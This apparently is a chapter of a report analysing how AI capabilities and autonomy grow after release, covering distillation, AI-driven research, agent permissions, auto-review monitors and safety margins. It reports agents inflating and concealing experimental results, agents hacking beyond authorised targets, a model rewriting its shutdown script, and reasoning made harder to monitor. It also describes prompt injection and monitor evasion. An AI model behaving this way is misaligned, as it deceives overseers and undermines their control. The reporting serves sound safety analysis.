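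Companies already train their models partly on data from other companies' models. Thinking Machines pretrained its open-weight model Inkling from scratch, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the final training phase used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

A company can also distill a model whose weights it can't get, by sending questions through the API and saving the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

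| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grades to use as rewards in training; politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision; later, Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; tool use and coordination |

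In some prompts, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the step-by-step reasoning that might have led to it. A student model can learn more from such an explanation than from the answer alone. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other firms' observations. But its announcement doesn't include those records or an estimate of how much the copying improved the three companies' models. Anthropic also competes with them and uses the episode to argue for controls on chip exports. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation in *Fortune*, describes it as part of a long dispute over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. If the accusation against Moonshot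 is right, Inkling may have learned some of Claude's habits secondhand.

Anthropic warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Capability limits are also unlikely to survive. A competitor could collect a million of the research assistant's answers on designing experiments and train an ordinary open-weight model on them. That model would learn the assistant's planning skill and keep whatever virology it had learned in pretraining. It would then have the combination that the assistant's developer withheld, even if the assistant's answers contained no virology.

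### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model may learn traits from its teacher's output that the text does not appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of a certain animal, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite much more often than it had before fine-tuning.

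The effect required teacher and student to share a base model. A small change to a network's weights slightly alters everything it writes, including the numbers it generates. When a student with the same starting weights is trained to imitate those numbers, its weights tend to shift in the same direction. If the student starts from different weights, there is no reason to expect that imitating the same numbers will produce the same preference.

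Later work makes the effect look fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with LoRA, the method Tinker uses, which trains a small set of added weights. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the student's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its fine-tuning, and in 0.9% when tested with a different one. Without fine-tuning, the figure was 8.9%.

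A successor with newly pretrained weights doesn't share its predecessor's base model, so traits should rarely reach it this way. The risk is greater when a company makes its next version by fine-tuning the same base model on the current version's output, especially with LoRA. These experiments passed on preferences rather than knowledge, so they aren't evidence that lists of numbers could teach a student model virology. But they do suggest that a company can't rule out every inherited tendency by reading the training data.

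### Code and engineering

A programmer who plays chess badly can write a program that plays it well. Similarly, an AI system that speeds up training software can help produce a model that is better than itself at almost anything, because the developer can then train for longer or run more experiments on the same chips.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes an early case at Google DeepMind. The AlphaEvolve system uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to score them, then builds on the best versions. It found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's own training, which made that operation 23% faster and shortened the whole training run by 1%. A company would need 69 successive savings of that size to halve its training time. But the tests were exact, so engineers could adopt the change without trusting the model's judgement.

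Agents now do much broader engineering work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". The term refers to a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, according to Fortune (2026).

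In November, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. A company can get a lot of help with its next model from such an uneven system, as long as its engineers know which tasks it does badly.

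### Research ideas

A new training method can help a successor more than any single batch of data, because developers can apply it to every later model. The system that comes up with the method has to choose a promising idea, test it fairly and recognise when it has failed, but it doesn't have to be good at the tasks the method improves.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI report a test of this called InnovationEval. Epoch started with a recent paper by human researchers on SDPO, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two AI agents that had never seen the paper to invent their own technique that beat a strong existing method. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

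GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Claude Fable 5, whose technique gave no improvement, but it apparently copied older methods it had access to. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO gave. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after accounting for how much the method slowed training and excluding gains that broke the task's rules.

Both agents exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that this was misleading. Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Reviewers had to check every result, which took some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

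The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still fell short of its results. Astra did best. It partly reconstructed SDPO without acknowledging it. These models therefore had difficulty carrying out a research idea even when they didn't have to invent it.

InnovationEval is demanding and so far covers only one discovery. Epoch chose a method that had already worked, and a competent human team with the same budget might well fail to find one as good. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Their result is evidence against full automation, but a model can still speed up research a good deal by running experiments that people devise.

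### How much faster is AI research?

Google and its AI chief have given rather different accounts of how much AI is speeding up AI research. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant end-to-end acceleration, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

The next month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train, debug and improve the next systems, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

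Both accounts could be true. AI might be doing a large share of the work while the remaining human steps limit the pace. AI might also be keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. But a company may describe the same facts differently in a safety report and in an interview.

Anthropic has allowed the closest outside look. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had staff working there for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR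 included every developer's models, the figure was 1.4.

Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have sped up to about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

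Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous.

Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The difference matters because companies tie safety commitments to thresholds such as a factor of two. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's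 Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Simpler measures can mislead in either direction. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence, partly because few people took it and partly because people judge poorly how much AI speeds them up. OpenAI counted 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, but *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) cautions against reading this as three extra researchers.

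Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in its code output by the second quarter of 2026. In a note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa used a standard economic model to estimate what this meant for research. If *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, their total output rises by a factor of

$$M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

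when β is one-half. The model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as deciding what to test. Suppose instead that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time at all, researchers who used to spend half their day on it could only double their other work, so they would have a use for only twice as much code. An eightfold increase means either that this strict version is wrong or that much of the new code adds little.

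Kwa gives the estimate as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree. One reader replied that their team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. If research at Anthropic is similar, the model overstates the gain.

### When the model works on its replacement

A limit applies to a particular model or system, and a successor has it only if somebody imposes it again. To keep the research assistant's limits in the next version, the company would have to filter the pretraining data and leave the browser out of the scaffold again. It would also have to filter any training data written by other models, because a model trained on unfiltered data could reintroduce some of the missing virology.

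The original limit still protects against misuse of the one product it applies to. Someone who wants help with a virus today gets none from that assistant, even if a later model could give it. The developer can decide separately what the next product should know.

Limiting a system's capabilities protects much less against power-seeking. Carlsmith's reason for limiting a system with bad objectives was that the system would have a harder time gaining influence. But a system that helps to train its successor may not need to hack or persuade anyone, because it can influence the successor through the examples it writes, the answers it grades highly and the code it changes. Removing its knowledge of viruses doesn't affect any of these. Removing its ability to do AI research would, but that ability consists largely of programming, statistics and careful reading, which the system needs for its ordinary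 work.

A developer can still limit the system's role in the project. OpenAI says people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. These checks work only if people understand what they are approving. In Epoch's test, both agents wrote misleading reports, and reviewers discovered this by examining the experiments and the agents' reasoning. Such checking gets harder as agents run more experiments than their supervisors can read. Fortune reports that OpenAI acknowledges it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

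Computing power is easier to supervise than ideas or code. A system that can propose a successor still can't pretrain one unless someone gives it the hardware. But Google DeepMind already lets AI agents manage part of the computing it uses to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

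## Why do developers add tools and autonomy after release?

Developers often loosen limits on AI systems to free people for other work, as agents that manage computing power do for engineers. Much of an agent's value comes from its access (the files, websites and programs it can use) and its autonomy (how long it can work without asking anyone). The research assistant has little of either. It has no browser, so a biologist has to find each paper and paste it in. If a rival sells an assistant that searches the literature itself and runs the statistics overnight, laboratories have an obvious reason to switch.

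Approvals also take time. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that by default has no internet access and lets it edit files only in one place. In its manual mode, Codex needs the user's approval to do anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use in which 720 out of 10,000 actions needed approval. If a person took 30 seconds over each request, answering them all would take six hours, and the agent would have to wait whenever nobody was there to answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business users who let software handle the approvals submit about 25% more code changes, though the people who chose this may already have been more productive.

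Carlsmith expected pressure toward full automation, because the faster AI systems get, the more they are slowed down by people checking their work. Carlsmith also considered building systems that pursue only short-term goals. Such systems would have less time to gain power and less reason to deceive anyone for later gain. But people want to automate long jobs, such as running factories and managing scientific experiments, so they will probably want systems with long-term goals too.

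Competition can add to the pressure. A company that would have spent longer on safety may accept more risk to keep up, and its rivals may then do the same. Carlsmith notes that this isn't inevitable. Drug companies also compete without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces keep standards up.

### From a text-only chatbot to unattended work

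ChatGPT could only read and write text when it launched on November 30, 2022. It gained 100 million users in two months, and Google responded with its own chatbot in February 2023, according to Gulf Times' *ChatGPT takes AI warfare to the next level with plugins* (2023). OpenAI began adding tools in March 2023. The table lists the main additions to ChatGPT and Codex since then.

| Date | What OpenAI added | Limits at launch | What OpenAI tested |
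|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Web browsing, running code, and plugins for other companies' services | Browser could only retrieve pages; code had no internet access | Ways to misuse the plugins |
| April 2024 | Memory between chats | Saved facts mainly when users asked | Recall of facts, in later versions |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, with a browser it can click and type in, a command line and access to users' files | No memory; user had to watch it on sensitive sites; restricted network access | Resistance to hidden instructions; asking before acting; refusing risky tasks |
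| April 2026 | Auto-review, in which a second AI agent approves Codex's actions | Codex stops after repeated denials | Share of dangerous actions blocked |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with faster computer use and better notes during long jobs | Refuses advanced hacking tasks; off by default for large businesses | Whether it exceeds its instructions or evades auto-review |

In 2023, OpenAI had staff and outsiders look for ways to misuse ChatGPT plugins. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) reports that, without safeguards, the testers could use them to send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions, but it gives no failure rates. OpenAI described cutting code off from the internet as the "right initial tradeoff", so it probably expected to relax this limit. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who had tested GPT-4 for the company, told the Financial Times (2023) that plugins risked leaving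 humans "out of the loop".

ChatGPT agent could do much of what the 2023 limits had ruled out, including filling in forms and making purchases. The main new danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the agent with Operator, an earlier product that could use a browser. The percentages show how often each system behaved safely.

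| Test | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions in a visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Not leaking data from the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Not fetching private data and leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asking the user before relevant actions | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

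The new agent had more access than Operator but did better than the o3 version on only one of these five tests. The first three tests were of the model without the monitors and filters OpenAI had placed around it. Before the most serious actions, such as completing a payment, the agent asked for confirmation at least 99.9% of the time. OpenAI also turned off memory, restricted the command line's network access and made users supervise the agent on sensitive sites, but said it might revisit each of these limits.

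Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent amid growing competition to build agents, and that it was the company's first product classed as High risk for biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. An outside review, *ChatGPT Agent*, objected that OpenAI did not seem to measure autonomy, even though autonomy appeared to be the main ability that would trigger the company's safeguards against misalignment.

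With auto-review, the 720 requests in OpenAI's example led to only three interruptions. The reviewing agent approved 713 and rejected seven, and Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections. In tests, the reviewer blocked 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far while trying to help, and 99.3% of actions caused by the main kinds of prompt injection. But OpenAI's testers could still mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review isn't designed to stop a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

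GPT-6 Astra can leave a question for the user and carry on with other work. If nobody answers, it makes reasonable assumptions, but it is supposed to wait for an answer before making consequential decisions. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident prompted a test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, in which researchers gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task and checked whether they attacked anything beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. On another set of computer tasks, designed to provoke misbehaviour, the misbehaviour rate was 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra.

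These are large improvements on a failure OpenAI already knew about. But when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, its written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, which makes unfamiliar failures harder to notice. OpenAI therefore added software that monitors Astra's reasoning and actions during use and stops anything that looks unauthorised.

### How autonomy grows in use

An agent can become more autonomous without a new release, because people give it more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this by measuring how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

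Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of Claude's turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust Claude more or given it more ambitious tasks. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly because many new users joined.

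Experienced users also approved fewer actions individually. People with under 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervised Claude, but by watching and stepping in when necessary.

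That is plausible, but users most often interrupted Claude to supply technical information or corrections, and next most often because it was slow or doing too much. More interruptions therefore don't show that users were better at catching dangerous actions. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually heavy users, who may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

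In a broader sample of actions by agents that customers built through Anthropic's API, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share involving a person was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could see only individual actions.

Autonomy lets a model use the skills it already has for longer and with less supervision. Anthropic thinks current models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, agents could become considerably more independent without anyone training another model.

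### Access that users grant themselves

Users often remove restrictions before the developer does. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of the tool's permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. About half of command-line users had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

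OpenAI's own staff did this too. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with the restrictions turned off.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Like OpenAI's auto-review, auto mode replaces most permission requests with an automatic check. To compare it with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

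The testers weren't working on their own projects, so the experiment may understate how careful people are with files they value. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them. Anthropic calls this a substantial improvement for someone who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

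Open-source agent frameworks leave still more to the user. With OpenClaw, one of the agents Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested for leaked passwords, the user chooses a model and decides which files, accounts and commands the agent can use. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can still refuse a request or close the account, but may not know what the agent is doing. Anthropic says it can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session, or whether a person checks the agent's work later. If the model is open-weight, the user can run it without the company.

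If a laboratory connected the research assistant's model to a framework like this, the developer would see only text requests, which it could easily mistake for ordinary questions about papers.

### When developers hold back

Business customers sometimes want less access. Anthropic left auto mode off for its enterprise and cloud customers so that their administrators could review it, although it planned to make it the default for them within about a month. OpenAI left Astra off by default in enterprise workspaces. Restrictions don't necessarily drive customers away. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that businesses were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models despite a backlash over cost and restrictions.

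Liability should also encourage caution. Carlsmith cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But a company may bear only part of the harm its AI system causes, which gives it less reason to prevent that harm. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly cite security and misuse as the reasons for their limits, so it is hard to tell how much the fear of lawsuits contributes.

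Governments can restrict access to AI models directly. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. A similar directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected that such restrictions undermined the American strategy for winning the AI race.

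Developers also keep some models for internal use. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to offer outside the company, unlike Claude Mythos Preview, which selected organisations could access. Withholding Model 2 is weak evidence of restraint, because Anthropic says it trains many exploratory models it never intends to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily for coding, work by agents and generating data.

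By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some staff feared executives would choose profits over safety.

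The sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the article doesn't show how common these views are. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it, but may do little to stop the model from seeking power, because it can still influence its successor. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

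### Planned widening or broken limits?

Developers seem to have planned to loosen most of these limits. OpenAI described its limits in 2023 and 2025 as provisional, and reported new tests as it gave its agents more access. No company in these cases promised to keep a limit permanently and then removed it.

A developer can report a poor test result and still release the product. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent even though it was worse than Operator with o3 at protecting private data and refusing risky financial tasks. OpenAI relied on other safeguards to make up for this, which may have been reasonable, but the release shows that it didn't require the new product to match the old one on every test.

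Astra's release is the clearest case of a stated threshold affecting a launch. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. On September 1, OpenAI said Astra had reached the critical level. The company said it would still release the model broadly soon, but would initially give only trusted testers its strongest hacking abilities. The release began two days later.

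The threshold delayed Astra and narrowed what most users could do with it. But OpenAI was revising its rules while holding back a valuable product, and at launch it already planned to loosen some of the cybersecurity restrictions within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026), so they had to reassure investors about growth as well as governments about safety. These facts are consistent with commercial pressure, but they don't show that it decided the outcome.

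The pressure to give Claude Code more autonomy came largely from users. Many had stopped reading permission requests or had turned them off before Anthropic changed the default, so the old limit was already much weaker than it appeared. Keeping manual approval as the default would have preserved a useful check for careful users, but probably not for those who approved everything.

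## How can tests and rules allow for later gains?

OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. It was keeping a safety margin, the gap between the capability a developer finds in tests and the level it considers dangerous. The margin has to cover both abilities the tests missed and abilities people add after release.

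Developers can uncover more of a model's capabilities in testing by giving it the best tools and scaffold they can find, along with a large token budget. If outsiders will be able to retrain the model, developers can also fine-tune it as an adversary would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The margin for later gains then mainly has to cover methods that nobody has discovered yet.

Developers don't always test this thoroughly. In the published history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests left out basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low. But Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step reasoning alone improved results on several benchmarks as much as using more than 9 times the training compute would, and Anthropic's policy at the time called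 for a buffer of only 6 times.

### The arithmetic of a margin

Developers can express a margin in effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with improvements in training methods. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), three times the compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms make nine times the effective compute. Compute-equivalent gain uses a similar enough unit that it can be roughly compared with effective compute.

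Suppose a model would become dangerous at *M* times its tested effective compute, and people later add *k* enhancements with independent gains *g*. The remaining margin is

$$M_{\text{left}} = \frac{M}{g_1 \times g_2 \times \cdots \times g_k}$$

If the margin divided by the total gain from enhancements falls below 1, the system has passed the dangerous level. With a margin of 4, a single enhancement worth 5 leaves 0.8. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than 5. Two independent gains of 5 and 3 multiply to 15 and leave 0.27.

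In practice, however, the gains from different enhancements overlap. Reasoning for longer and choosing among many answers may both correct the same careless mistakes, so a model that already does one gains less from the other. The table shows two enhancements that are each worth 5 on their own.

| How much of the second gain repeats the first | Combined gain | What remains of a margin of 4 | What remains of a margin of 20 |
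|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Half, on a logarithmic scale | 11.2 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| All | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |

A margin of 4 fails in every row, and a margin of 20 holds only if the gains overlap. Nobody knows which row is realistic. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried to estimate how quickly such gains build up and concluded that the data were insufficient. It listed how enhancements combine as an important unknown. It also wanted to measure dangerous abilities directly, since a gain of 5 on a coding benchmark may be no help to someone using the research assistant to plan virology experiments.

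The developer also has to know *M*, which means predicting how capable a larger model would be. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it couldn't confidently predict the 6-times buffer with its methods. It had used observations and rough predictions instead, which it thought was acceptable while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. OpenAI's approach with Astra avoids this calculation, but a developer whose tests miss a lot may wrongly believe it has ruled the threshold out.

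### What triggers a new test

The sooner a developer retests a model, the smaller the safety margin it needs for capability gains between tests. It can schedule tests by growth in compute, time elapsed, or changes to the model's tools and training.

Early frameworks set numerical thresholds for when to retest a model. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic at first tested every three months, then extended this to six because short deadlines led to rushed work. From October 2024, its policy also called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. These rules counted improvements made after a model's original training had finished.

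Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, works differently.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | Separate analysis of a public model that is significantly more capable than those already analysed; 30 days to report on a significantly riskier internal model | Tests before deployment; possible lighter tests when it releases an updated model |
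| Elapsed time | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | A check every 6 months on whether the most capable models need a new report |
| New tools or further training | No separate trigger for tools added to an existing model | A new report if further training or new integrations undermine the case for accepting the risk |
| Allowance for later gains | Each Risk Report covers all public models again | Treats one-time tests as a lower bound and adds "appropriate" margins |

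OpenAI allows for later gains more explicitly than Anthropic does, but it also allows itself exceptions, such as skipping a report when it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Its examples of new integrations involve its own systems. A customer's much better scaffold could still lead to a new test, but only if OpenAI noticed it and judged that the risk had materially changed. Under Anthropic's schedule, the same scaffold could go unexamined until the next Risk Report.

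Google DeepMind's framework reached version 3.0 in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It uses alert thresholds, which are meant to flag a model that may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. These thresholds build a margin for later gains into the test, but the company still has to guess how much the model could gain before then.

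In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds need margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly, and that better scaffolding can require new safeguards even when the model hasn't changed.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The median was 17% on the part of the assessment that covers thresholds and margins. A company that copied the best competitor on each criterion in that part would have scored only 39%, the lowest such result for any part. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition it is hard to say what a margin should protect.

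These grades cover what companies had written by 2025, and their practice may have been better or worse. Anthropic has since replaced its framework. But Stelling and colleagues' complaint about vague wording still applies to OpenAI's "appropriate" margins, because outsiders can't check whether a margin has run out if its size isn't stated.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

The developer of a hosted model can add safeguards or withdraw it after each test, so the margin only has to last until the next one. With open weights, the margin has to last for as long as anyone keeps a copy and can find something new to do with it.

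On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes many of its models' weights, set out rules for releasing its most capable ones. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assesses each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model can therefore be in the lowest tier for chemical and biological risks and the highest for cyberattacks. DeepSeek also approves the hosted service and the open weights separately.

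| Tier | Level in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models it uses for comparison | Analysis against the company's red lines, stronger safeguards and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | A documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

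*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that, for L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release and considers publishing the model in stages. That preference would favour data filtering over a filter on the company's servers.

DeepSeek also tests models intended for open release without the safeguards of its hosted service, since people who download the weights won't have them. In an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. Testing without these safeguards still leaves the model's own refusals in place, so it can't replace testing the model after fine-tuning it as an adversary would.

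A model's tier also depends on what competitors have released. If another company publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model that would have been L2 in January may be L1 in June without having become any safer. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure themselves against competitors can weaken their standards together. DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this by recording a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. The L3 rule is stricter because it compares the model with a red line, but 程 points out that it is still an open question how to quantify the margin.

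### A judgement that expires

A developer can also argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Stelling and colleagues call this an inability argument. They distinguish it from control arguments, in which the developer claims that safeguards would prevent the harm, and alignment arguments, in which the developer claims that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misalignment poses a low risk of catastrophe, partly because of what the models are unable to do. Its first main claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that these capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes and that they might change suddenly with scale.

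METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither.

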